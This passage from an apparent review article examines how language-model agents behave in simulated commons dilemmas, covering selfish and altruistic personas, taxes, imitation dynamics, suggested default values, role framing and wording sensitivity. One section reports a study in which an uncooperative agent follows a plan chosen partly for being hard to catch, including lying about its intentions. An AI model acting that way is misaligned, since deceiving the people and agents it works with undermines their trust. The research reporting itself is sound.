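Another experiment showed players how much of the biosphere remained. With 2,000 blocks at the start, attacks fell from 284 to 223 per run, but every run still ended in extinction. With 10,000, players who could see the stock left 57% of it, compared with 73% for those who could not. Bhandary and colleagues write in their abstract that this information reduced depletion, but it increased depletion in the larger biosphere. They reasonably suggest in the text that players became less careful once they knew the stock was safe.

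This is hard to explain with a fixed selfish or cooperative disposition, because the players used more when they learned that plenty remained, though their instructions and goals were otherwise the same. The extra use may not have been a mistake, since every run with 10,000 blocks lasted to the end in both conditions. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only five runs.

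The fixed-preference players could not have responded to this information, because their production rule did not include the size of the biosphere. A designer could add it to the rule, but would first have to think of it and decide how strongly players should respond.

### What each kind of agent is good for

The main advantage of a rule-based agent is that researchers can change one part of its decision and rerun the simulation. If they suspect that imitation is spreading overfishing, they can make villagers less sensitive to wealth and leave everything else unchanged. With a language model, they would have to change the prompt, and a sentence meant to make an agent less greedy may also change how it interprets the task.

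*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) recounts long-standing complaints that rule-based modellers oversimplify people and choose rules because they seem sensible. Other researchers could rarely replicate the results, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make agents more lifelike but harder to validate, because the models' answers vary from run to run and the reasons for a particular answer are hard to trace.

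Language lets agents suggest things that no designer planned. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) notes that traditional agents barely capture communication that depends on context. In Gupta and colleagues' village, the rule-based agents can propose only a number. DeepSeek-R1's villagers eventually proposed a common fund to keep poorer villagers alive, and named two who should get help first. However, the simulation as described had no way to transfer savings, so the villagers could not carry out the policy they had adopted.

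Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tried a compromise by asking a language model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The program played the game without calling the model again. Researchers can read such a program before using it and test it thoroughly. For four-player, seven-round games, Willis and colleagues ran each program against all 5,461 possible histories of how many opponents had cooperated.

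In one of Willis and colleagues' games, players choose between restrained and intensive harvesting of a common-pool resource. In the programs they inspected, the models' strategies depended mainly on the remaining stock and less on what other players had done. However, the code doesn't show why a model chose its strategy, and a fixed program can't respond to situations its conditions don't cover.

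### Why agreement proves little

Bertolotti and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their results resemble those of earlier rule-based versions of the game. In both, for instance, players with more information were more likely to survive. This agreement helps check that the new program works, but it does not show that either kind of agent makes decisions realistically.

One reason is that very different rules can produce the same overall pattern. Larooij and Törnberg point out that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient for an outcome, but not that it is necessary. The environment alone can also produce agreement, as it did on the river, where upstream farmers had the first claim on the water.

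Fitting makes agreement even easier to obtain. Bhandary and colleagues could choose from many combinations of ten preferences, and there will always be a closest 1% of runs, however poor the match. To test the match, they could fit the preferences to one set of language-model runs and then use them to predict another set with a different starting biosphere.

The two kinds of agent may not be independent either. Bertolotti and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini had prior knowledge of commons dilemmas and that its training data may have included similar games. If a language model was trained on descriptions of rule-based simulations, it may reproduce their results without using the same process, or any process that people use.

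A simulation's overall result can be stable even when its agents' behaviour is not. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, give the example of a simulated social network that always splits into like-minded groups, while individual agents end up in different groups from run to run. Similarly, two villages could survive for the same length of time even if overfishing ended one and starvation ended the other.

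Different results from the two kinds of agent can also mislead if the comparison changes too much at once. Gupta and colleagues found that mixed groups did best in the rich lake with rule-based villagers but not consistently with language-model villagers. The two versions differed in how villagers decided, but also in how they learned from neighbours, set norms and identified offenders. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) has a more controlled design, based on a classic model of residential segregation. One agent uses a language model to classify its neighbours, and all the others use the usual rule.

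Researchers can test an explanation more directly by adding the proposed cause and checking each step that should follow. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this in a public goods game by telling language-model agents that they were willing to pay to make a point. Punishments rose from 6.7 per run to about 22. More punishment generally helped the group survive in the rule-based village. In the public goods game, the average contribution rose by 1.45 credits out of a possible 20, but agents contributed slightly less often.

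In another of their games, agents told to copy those around them contributed more, as a theory of spreading cooperation would predict. But they already contributed more in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's contribution, so copying could not have caused that initial increase. A comparison of final totals alone would have appeared to support the theory.

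## Agents told to be selfish or altruistic

A behavioural profile is easy to add and is often just one sentence. If that sentence greatly changes how much an agent takes, overuse depends heavily on who writes the prompt. The river simulation by Shi and colleagues is one test of this, because they ran every combination of three language models and three profiles.

### Three profiles on one river

The table gives the budgets of the poorest and richest households after 100 years, for ordinary language-model farmers and for those who played the model-written game. Shi and colleagues call the selfish profile "rational".

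| Farmers | Altruistic | Balanced | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, DeepSeek-R1 | −1,204 / 1,638 | −2,792 / 1,722 | −7,133 / 2,850 |
| Ordinary, gpt-oss-20b | −2,250 / 1,782 | −1,438 / 1,572 | −5,250 / 2,494 |
| Ordinary, QwQ-32B | −970 / 2,193 | −1,504 / 1,953 | −1,215 / 3,250 |
| Model-written game, DeepSeek-R1 | −668 / 1,837 | −399 / 1,717 | −3,874 / 2,814 |
| Model-written game, gpt-oss-20b | −3,122 / 2,138 | −278 / 1,914 | −895 / 2,872 |
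| Model-written game, QwQ-32B | −1,157 / 1,847 | −3,874 / 2,850 | −3,874 / 2,850 |

The poorest household did worse under the selfish profile in nine of the table's 12 comparisons with the balanced or altruistic profile. With DeepSeek-R1 farmers, for example, it owed about six times as much when the farmers were selfish as when they were altruistic. Shi and colleagues write that the poorest household consistently did worse under the selfish profile, with one tie as the only exception, but it did better in two comparisons. With ordinary QwQ-32B farmers, it owed 1,215 units under the selfish profile and 1,504 under the balanced one. With gpt-oss-20b in the model-written game, it owed 895 under the selfish profile and 3,122 under the altruistic one.

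The altruistic profile was not reliably better than the balanced one either. In three of the six rows, it left the poorest household deeper in debt.

The pattern is steadier for the richest household, which ended with more money under the selfish profile than under any other in every row, except for one tie with the balanced profile. This is consistent with selfish farmers near the source taking more water.

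The poorest household's budget is a less direct measure of restraint, because some of the debt comes from paying to irrigate dry fields. With the selfish profile, an average of 97% of ordinary DeepSeek-R1 households irrigated, compared with 46% of QwQ-32B households. Downstream DeepSeek-R1 farmers evidently kept paying for water that never reached them, while many QwQ-32B farmers stopped. Much of the difference between debts of 7,133 and 1,215 may therefore come from how well the two models pursued the same selfish goal.

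### A tax instead of an instruction

The expert's version of the river used no profiles, but it could tax each farmer τ × (s + s′) × s, where s is the number of fields the farmer plans and s′ is the number the neighbour plans.

Suppose the river can water everything two neighbours plant, and each watered field brings in 5 units after irrigation costs, as in the original model. Without a tax, a farmer earns the most by irrigating all ten permitted fields, which brings in 50. Now set τ at 0.25 and suppose the neighbour plans seven fields:

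| Fields planned | Income | Tax | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 35 | 24.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 42.5 | 7.5 |

The farmer now does best with six or seven fields. The neighbour faces the same calculation, so in equilibrium each plants six or seven instead of ten.

In the full simulation, a rate of 0.25 left the poorest household with savings of 4,042 units instead of a debt of 246. Raising the rate to 1 slightly reduced the lowest budget, from 4,042 to 3,950, and the highest, from 4,620 to 4,550. Shi and colleagues conclude that describing a disposition in the prompt is not enough to produce sustainable behaviour, and that changing the payoffs works better.

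The main objection is that no language model faced the tax. The Gambit program calculated the taxed farmers' choices, so the comparison changes both the incentive and the decision-maker. Changing the decision-maker matters a good deal by itself. Even without the tax, the program's farmers had a smaller lowest debt and a larger highest budget than those in any of the 18 runs with profiles. The jump from −246 to 4,042 is good evidence that the tax works on farmers who calculate their best choice correctly, but it doesn't show how a language model would respond.

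We also can't assume that a model would respond in the same way. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) found in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* that small models with an assigned role often ignored payoffs, even though the prompt listed them in full.

Shi and colleagues could settle the question by testing language-model farmers without a profile, once with the tax and once without it. The farmers should have the expert's payoff formula, the same choice of zero to ten fields, and the same ban on planting more than they can afford. Repeating both runs with each profile would show whether the tax or the profile has the larger effect on the same decision-maker.

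It is also unclear whether this comparison is really between incentives and values. Shi and colleagues describe the reported budgets as income from farming and fishing, which suggests that the tax influenced the farmers' choices but was never deducted from their savings. If so, the tax worked like a change in the farmers' preferences, which the program then acted on perfectly. A profile is also meant to change the farmer's preferences, but the language model has to work out what it implies for the number of fields.

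Shi and colleagues call the outcome at the highest tax rate altruistic, but a farmer who cared about the neighbours would behave differently. In a wet year, when there is enough water for everyone, an altruist has little reason to leave fields dry, but the tax still discourages irrigation. The formula also charges the downstream neighbour at the same rate as the upstream one, who does more harm.

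### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues asked three models to write "collective" and "selfish" strategies as short programs. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. This avoided one weakness of the river study, which had only one result per condition.

One of the three games is a commons dilemma with a stock that grows back. Each player chooses between restrained and intensive harvesting, which takes twice as much. Players cannot communicate, and after each round they learn only how many of the others chose restrained harvesting.

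With four players, the stock starts at 16, the most the environment can hold. A restrained player takes an eighth of the stock and an intensive one takes a quarter. If S′ is what they leave behind, the stock in the next round is

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/16),

up to a maximum of 16. If all four hold back, each gets 2 and they leave 8, which grows back to 16. They can repeat this for all 20 rounds and earn 40 each. If all four harvest intensively, each gets 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because no stock remains to grow.

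The cases in between are more interesting. The following totals assume that every player makes the same choice in all 20 rounds.

| Intensive players out of four | Each intensive player earns | Each restrained player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 23 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4 | – |

A single intensive player earns only 6 more over the whole game than if everyone had held back, while each of the others earns 17 less. From round 13 on, the stock is so low that even the intensive player gets less than the 2 per round that restraint by all would have provided. If a second player also plays intensively, everyone earns less, and the second player's own earnings fall from 23 to 12.5. In a small group, a selfish player who thinks ahead may therefore have good reason to hold back.

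The temptation to harvest intensively is much stronger in a group of 64, where the stock starts at 256 and everything else scales accordingly. One player who does so earns about 79 over the game instead of 40, while the others lose less than 1 each and the stock settles at about 98% of its maximum. The group is just as vulnerable, however, because in a group of any size the stock dwindles towards nothing if more than a third of the players always harvest intensively.

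### How three models understood the words

Willis and colleagues recorded how often each program cooperated in the seven-round tests mentioned earlier, which covered every possible history of a four-player game. Cooperating means harvesting with restraint in the resource game and contributing in the public goods game.

| Model | Resource game, collective | Resource game, selfish | Public goods, collective | Public goods, selfish |
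|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% | 67% | 9% |

Every model cooperated more when told to be altruistic than when told to be selfish. In the resource game, the difference in cooperation rate was 52 percentage points for GPT, 23 for Claude and 21 for Gemini. Gemini's collective strategies cooperated only slightly more often than Claude's selfish ones. In the public goods game, the difference for Claude was much larger, at 60 points.

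These percentages do not measure restraint in a typical game. Each extra round multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so three quarters of the histories Willis and colleagues tested lead to the seventh and final round. In that round, there is no future stock to protect, and the group earns most if everyone harvests intensively. A low rate may therefore include many sensible decisions to stop saving at the end, especially for Gemini, whose collective strategies often did this.

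The selfish strategies also included some foresight. Claude's tended to start aggressively and then hold back in later rounds, when the stock was probably running low. In those rounds, they cooperated more than its collective strategies did. An agent that cuts back to protect its own future harvest is still following a selfish instruction.

Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude to avoid depending on a single word. In the resource game, "collective" produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those produced by "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". This happened with all three models, but not in the other two games. Perhaps "collective" suggests maximising the group's total harvest, while the other words suggest giving something up.

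### Mixed groups

Next, Willis and colleagues drew groups of 4 to 256 programs from a single model, with every proportion of collective to selfish programs. They scored each group's total earnings from 0%, where everyone takes the whole stock in the first round, to 100%, where everyone holds back until the last round and then takes everything. In the resource game, 0% equals 4 per player and 100% equals 42. A group that holds back in all 20 rounds scores about 95%.

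In groups of four, Gemini's programs did well in the resource game whatever the mixture, even when all of them were selfish. Their cooperation rate was only 12%, but that rate comes mostly from final-round decisions and includes many histories in which the opponents behaved badly. Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round. If every program harvests intensively in that round, the stock is permanently destroyed, so an early decision to hold back can matter more than many later ones.

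Gemini's advantage in groups of four reversed in larger groups, so testing only at the smaller size would have led a developer to pick the wrong model for a group of 64. With 64 players, even a group made up entirely of Gemini's collective programs reached only about half of the possible score. Collective programs from Claude and GPT did well in groups of every size, but their results fell as selfish programs became more common. In mostly selfish groups, their results fell further as the group grew.

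### When users copy whoever does well

If people can choose how to instruct their assistants, they may copy the instructions of people who earn more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, every user played in at least four randomly formed groups, then compared results with one other user and either copied that user's model and attitude or kept their own. The probability of copying followed the formula used in Gupta and colleagues' fishing village, with payoffs between 0 and 1 in place of savings. The strength of imitation, β, was set to 1, so a user had a 50% chance of copying someone with an equal payoff, and a user with the lowest possible payoff had a 73% chance of copying someone with the highest. Occasional random changes kept every combination of model and attitude available.

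After 2,000 generations of the resource game, groups of four reached 91% of the possible score and groups of 64 reached 15%. These scores correspond to earnings of about 39 per player in the small groups and about 10 in the large ones. Users with collective instructions made up 56% of the population when groups had four players and 19% when they had 64.

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between groups. When groups are small, some consist only of collective programs by chance, and their high earnings attract imitators. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 four-player groups is entirely collective, but this practically never happens in groups of 64. The payoffs also favor intensive players in large groups, because each does little damage to its own future harvest.

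Agents told to be selfish did not always overuse the resource. When Willis and colleagues strengthened imitation by raising β to 4, the share of collective users in groups of four fell to 12%, yet the group score rose to 94%, close to the best possible. This happened because 87% of the users had ended up with Gemini and a selfish instruction, and the programs produced by that combination preserve the stock in small groups. In groups of 64, the score fell to 8%.

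The difference between small and large groups persisted in every setting Willis and colleagues tried, including weaker imitation and more games per generation. But their players are anonymous and cannot communicate, and each program is fixed before the game starts. The fishers in GovSim can discuss a limit and see who broke it, which reduces the advantage of taking more in a large group. Willis and colleagues present their results as a guide to where imitation pushes a population, not to how fast a real population would get there.

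*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models' tendency to cooperate persisted under selection in populations of 12 agents. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with Willis and colleagues' result, but leaves open whether population size or selection method explains the difference.

### One uncooperative agent with a plan

Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested GovSim groups of four agents, one of them uncooperative. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini groups had perfect scores in the baseline, but with an uncooperative agent, GPT-5-mini groups lasted the full year in only 20% of runs and GPT-4.1-mini groups never did. The stock lasted six months on average with GPT-5-mini and about five with GPT-4.1-mini, and agents collected less than half as much as in the baseline.

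The uncooperative agent had a detailed plan, not just a one-line disposition. Before each run, a language model drafted several plans that specified how much the agent should take each month and what it should say. The system discarded plans that broke the rules and picked the best of the rest, judging them partly on how much the agent would gain and how hard the agent would be to catch. It revised the chosen plan after every round of conversation.

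The collapses therefore show how much damage a well-prepared agent can do, but they show very little about how a model interprets an instruction to be selfish. In one of Piatti and colleagues' runs, the other agents persuaded a selfish newcomer to fish less, but an agent is harder to persuade when its prompt already contains next month's catch.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried six kinds of behaviour with GPT-4.1-mini. Greed and grabbing early ended the fishery fastest. Lying about intentions let it last longer, and punishing others did the least damage because the agent acted only when somebody else had overfished. In another of the six, panic buying, the prompt has the agent take too much early because it expects the others to do so. This has little to do with greed and is the same failed coordination described in the first section.

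### Does the instruction always work?

Some models also respond to the degree of selfishness or altruism in their instructions. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had models play *Port of Mars*, a game in which players must share the upkeep of a habitat while pursuing their own goals. It gave each player an angle expressing how much that player cared about others. A player at 0 degrees cares only about its own reward, one at 90 degrees cares only about the others' average reward, and one below 0 prefers that the others do badly. A player at −15 degrees put three blocks of time per round into shared upkeep, and one at 60 degrees put in seven.

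But in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), two of the five models, Qwen and Grok, cooperated substantially more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one, at every payoff size tested. GPT also cooperated more with the selfish persona when payoffs were fractions of a unit, but the persona had no effect at larger payoffs. The study does not identify the cause. Researchers who use personas to create selfish and altruistic agents therefore need to check that the agents differ as intended.

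### Agents with no stated disposition

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games, one of which involved a common-pool resource that could collapse. It used 24 different profiles and, unlike the river study, also included a condition with no profile.

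Each model played one to five rounds against a single scripted partner. The prompt gave the partner's rule, such as always taking the same amount or copying the model's last move. The model did not have to guess what its partner would do, which largely rules out failed coordination as an explanation. The program also reported an environmental score, which in the resource game depended on changes in the stock and did not affect anyone's earnings.

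From the choices, Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight a model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and the environment. Their measure of altruism is a number a between 0 and 1, with earnings valued as

(1 − a) × own earnings + a × partner's earnings.

An agent with a = 0 ignores what its partner earns, and one with a = 0.5 counts both agents' earnings equally. Together with a, the researchers estimated the probability that the agent looked only one round ahead, a discount factor, and several kinds of inconsistency. They could therefore attribute a choice that might otherwise look selfish to short-sighted planning.

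Without a profile, all three models had an estimated altruism close to 0 in every game. In the resource game, the weight they gave the environment was also close to 0. But in simple one-off tasks, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else, the same models valued the two players' earnings about equally and gave the environment considerable weight.

Poor planning alone cannot explain this difference. Abels and colleagues found that even in the last round of each game, with no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their choices in the simple tasks would predict. This is some of the best evidence that language models can act selfishly in a shared-resource game without being told to.

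In this game, heavy harvesting by either player lowers the return on every unit of effort. A purely selfish agent therefore has reason to limit its own effort, which also leaves more for its partner, so selfish preferences do not necessarily lead to overuse. The estimates are also limited because Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, and they acknowledge that their method cannot separate preferences from planning with certainty.

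Profiles had a large effect on the agents' estimated altruism. Averaged over the three games, it was 0.05 for agents told to care only about their own earnings and 0.93 for those told to care only about their partner's. Smaller differences between profiles had little effect. Agents told to give earnings a third of their total concern and agents told to give them half had almost the same weight, 0.47 and 0.48.

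Telling agents to care only about the environment worked much less well in the resource game than in other games. The estimated weight should have been 1. It was 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource game. The rules of the resource game may partly explain this. When the stock is full, players can take as much as will grow back without lowering the environmental score, so an agent devoted to the environment can harvest for its own benefit without breaking its instruction.

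## Small changes of wording, suggested values and job titles

A behavioural profile is an instruction about what to care about, so we would expect it to change how much an agent takes. A researcher may also call the resource a lake or a pasture, give the agent a job title, or fill in a number where the answer goes. These details contain no such instruction and don't change what any choice earns. If they also change withdrawals, a single measurement of how much a model takes depends partly on how the researcher wrote the prompt.

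### A number already filled in

When an online form comes with a value filled in, people tend to keep it. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested whether language models do the same in the one-round token game from the first section. They added two sentences to the end of the prompt. The first gave the model's extraction for this round, for example 26 tokens. The second described that number as a default or a suggestion and said the model could choose another.

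They tried six amounts: 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30. Eleven is close to the social optimum, 18 is close to the Nash equilibrium, and the pool is worth nothing if everyone takes 23. They included 26 because no standard solution of the game recommends it. If all four players took 26, each would lose 7.8 units.

Before a language model writes a number, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The researchers read these probabilities directly instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. If a model wrote 26 as two separate digits, they multiplied the probability of a 2 by the probability that a 6 would follow. They then calculated

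net pull = probability of an amount when it is filled in − probability of the same amount when nothing is filled in.

For example, if a suggestion raises the probability that a model chooses 26 from 5% to 65%, the net pull is 0.60. A negative value means the suggestion made the model less likely to choose that amount.

| How the prompt described the number | Average net pull | Probability that Qwen3.5-9B chose 26 |
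|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the model can change it | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Shown by default, and the model should select "whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Suggested by the system, and the model should choose its preferred number | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The averages cover seven models and all six amounts, except where the researchers could not see enough of the probabilities. The last two wordings end with almost the same permission, but their averages differ by 0.28. Qwen3.5-9B almost never chose 26 with one wording and chose it nine times out of ten with the other.

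These effects are large enough to matter for the resource, since the equilibrium and the social optimum differ by only 6.9 tokens per player. On average, filling in 11 lowered the models' mean choice by 5.5 tokens, and filling in 23 raised it by 3.3.

The permissive wording, "whatever number you prefer", had the lowest average for each of the six amounts, so it weakened good suggestions as well as bad ones. But it didn't work on every model. GPT-5.1 still chose 26 with a probability of 0.97, and GPT-5.4 was more likely to choose 26 with the permissive wording (0.50) than with the neutral one (0.27).

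Some models took account of the suggested number. Llama-3.3-70B almost always accepted 18 under three of the four wordings, but almost never accepted 26 under any of them. This is roughly what a selfish player would do if it expected the other three to follow the same suggestion, because the best reply to three players who take 18 each is 19, and to three who take 26 each, it is 7. GPT-5.1 chose 26 more than 90% of the time under every wording and appears to have simply accepted the number.

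Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the choice of model, but their figures don't clearly support this. Averaged over the four wordings, net pull ranged from 0.32 for Llama to 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B, a wider range than the 0.42 to 0.70 between wordings. Their evidence better supports a related conclusion, that how readily a model follows a suggestion depends on the model and the wording together.

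They also found that suggestions had more effect when they conflicted with a model's own leaning. With the neutral wording, the average net pull was 0.58 for conflicting suggestions and 0.25 for agreeing ones. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a suggestion can add at most 0.10 to the probability of an amount that a model already chooses 90% of the time. They identified each model's leaning by comparing only the six amounts they tested. GPT-5.4 counted as leaning towards 30, but it can have chosen 30 at most 5% of the time without the suggestion, because filling in 30 raised that probability by 0.95.

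A model's response to suggestions in the token game did not predict its response in a second game. In the second game, four players each decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, and all of them lost 90% of their remaining money if the total was below 60. With the neutral wording, GPT-5.4's average net pull was 0.63 in the token game but only 0.04 in the second game. Llama's was 0.35 in the token game and 0.97 in the second. In both games, suggestions had less effect when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30.

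Each model made a single decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last once the models saw the results. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the GPT models and told every model not to explain its choice, which left the models little room to work out the payoffs. The researchers could not test Claude or Gemini because they needed access to the probabilities. If all agents in a simulation were copies of one model and read the same suggestion, the suggestion would probably push them all in the same direction, so their mistakes would add up instead of cancelling out.

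### Job titles and payoff tables

Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested whether agents follow their payoffs or their assigned roles. The four agents were an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chose between two actions. For example, the industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, and the citizen could buy cheap goods or pay more for green ones. The four green actions together formed a Nash equilibrium in 41 of the 53 scenarios, and the four harmful actions did in the other 12.

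This game is quite different from sharing a fishery because the agents act only once, no stock shrinks or regrows, and each agent chooses from a different pair of actions. The harmful equilibrium fits only loosely the name Manoranjan and Gaikwad give it, a tragedy of the commons, because in a true commons dilemma everyone, including the industrialist, would be better off if all held back. In their example payoff table, the industrialist earns 15 if everyone chooses the harmful action and 3 if everyone chooses the green one.

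In half the conditions, each agent received a short description of its role. The industrialist, for instance, preferred profit but worried that scandals could lead to strict regulation. In the other half, the agents were just numbered players. The researchers also varied whether agents saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions or had to infer the incentives from a story. They ran each scenario five times per condition with each of four fairly small open-weight models.

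The table shows how often the groups reached an equilibrium, first in the green scenarios and then in the harmful ones.

| Model | Role, payoffs hidden | Role, payoffs shown | No role, payoffs hidden | No role, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 0% | 99.5% / 0% | 97.6% / 0% | 93.2% / 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 0% | 90.2% / 0% | 98.0% / 0% | 50.2% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% / 6.7% | 97.6% / 0% | 95.6% / 6.7% | 52.7% / 65.0% |
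| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% / 0% | 74.6% / 0% | 96.1% / 0% | 16.6% / 90.0% |

The evidence that a role can override payoffs comes from the two Qwen models. When shown the payoffs, they often reached the harmful equilibrium without roles but never with them. Llama and Mistral never reached it in any condition, so roles can't explain that result.

Even for Qwen, a score of 0% can include agents that followed their payoffs, because a run counted as reaching the harmful equilibrium only if all four agents chose the matching actions. When agents had roles and could see the payoffs, no group in the harmful scenarios reached that equilibrium, but no group chose all four green actions either, so the agents must have split. In one published example from this condition, a Qwen industrialist chose to pollute because it had a higher payoff. If the activist in the same group had campaigned, the run would have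 counted as a failure to follow payoffs, even though the industrialist had followed them.

Removing the role also changed the instructions. The numbered players were told that they were "in a strategic game" and should choose an action based on the payoff information, which could have increased harmful choices by itself. Keeping the roles and adding an instruction to maximise payoffs could test this. Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote such a version as one of seven ways to describe the roles, but they did not report its results separately. They report only that the seven descriptions led to more than two different outcomes per scenario on average.

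With no role assigned and the payoffs shown, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 90% of the harmful scenarios but only 16.6% of the green ones. An agent that reliably maximised its payoff should have done well in both. The payoff table and the talk of a strategic game may have encouraged ruthless choices even where the green action paid more.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports a weaker effect of the same kind in realistic stories based on two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made equilibrium choices 7.7 percentage points more common and choices that were best for the group 10.6 points less common, averaged over 14 models. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma,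 most models defected.

However, a payoff table changes the agent's information as well as the tone. An agent that reads only a story has to guess how much each action is worth, so adding the numbers may correct its guess as well as make the situation feel more like a game.

### What the game is called

A name can change an agent's choices even after the agent has read the rules. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had groups of four GPT-4o-mini agents play a public goods game. Each agent had $20 and got back 40 cents for every dollar it contributed to the shared pool.

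Two of the agents in each group were told they were playing the "Teamwork Game", and the other two the "Taxation Game". In ten one-round games, the Teamwork players contributed more than 60% of their money on average and the Taxation players less than 40%. In a version with five rounds, the averages started at 75% and 30% but ended at 55% and 45%.

Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the narrowing gap to the name's effect wearing off. But players who had read different names shared one pool, and a moderator announced the outcome. The Teamwork players may have given less because the pool was smaller than they had expected, and the Taxation players more because it was larger. Having all four players read the same name would help separate these explanations.

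"Teamwork" also suggests what behaviour the others expect, so responding to it is not necessarily irrational. Not every new story has such an effect, however. Llama's contributions barely changed when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their public goods game as a community project.

### The same arithmetic with fish, sheep and factories

GovSim is a more direct test for shared resources, because its fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios follow the same arithmetic. The table shows, by scenario, how many of Piatti and colleagues' runs lasted the full year for the five models with at least one such run.

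| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-4-turbo did better than Claude-3 Opus in the fishery but worse in the pasture, so their ranking depends on which scenario a researcher tests. Piatti and colleagues suggest that a fishery is easier to reason about, which fits the results for the GPT models, but Claude-3 Opus did at least as well with sheep as with fish. With only five runs, the difference between three successes and four means little, but the drop from four successes in the pasture to none in the pollution scenario is harder to attribute to chance.

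The story also affected whether a hint helped. In the fishery, the universalization sentence, which states the sustainable limit, raised Llama-3-70B from no successful runs to five out of five. In the pasture, every group given the corresponding sentence still used up the grass in the first month. The pasture version mentioned both flocks of sheep and hectares of grass, so the model had more to misunderstand. If that caused the failures, they were planning mistakes and not signs of greed.

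Curvo and colleagues changed the story more drastically in their scenario about a house full of trash. It is a less clean test of wording because a large number helps the group instead of harming it. They also translated the fishery instructions into Japanese, partly to see whether a language associated with a more collectivist culture would make agents more cooperative. The translation hardly changed survival times. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months and GPT-4o-mini still lasted one, while GPT-4o lasted eleven instead of twelve.

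They conclude that the language of the instructions made no significant difference, but it changed catches more than survival. The average DeepSeek-V3 agent caught about 119 tonnes over the year with English instructions and 86 with Japanese ones. The average GPT-4o agent caught about 71 tonnes with English instructions and 87 with Japanese ones. The published results for Japanese don't include a measure of variation between runs, so these differences may be due to chance.

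Even the size of the numbers can affect how models behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports that models cooperated at different rates when researchers multiplied every payoff in a repeated game by the same amount, which leaves the best choices unchanged. Researchers should therefore check whether describing a catch in kilograms instead of tonnes changes how much the agents take.

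### From one prompt to a claim about a model

Gharagozlou (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, proposes a definition that covers all of these cases: a model is strategically robust if its action probabilities stay the same when the language changes but the payoffs do not. The paper's data come from the much older GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which sometimes chose differently when a game was about business than when it was about sharing with friends.

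Newer models can be sensitive to even less meaningful changes, such as the format of a persona description. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and described the same strategic persona in plain, descriptive or tabular form. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

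Reframing the game in terms of morality or risk had smaller effects, and the largest difference ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on the model. Changing how the prompt presented past rounds made a difference of 1 to 14 points. Some of the persona effect may come from meaning rather than format, because descriptions that a researcher considers equivalent can have different connotations.

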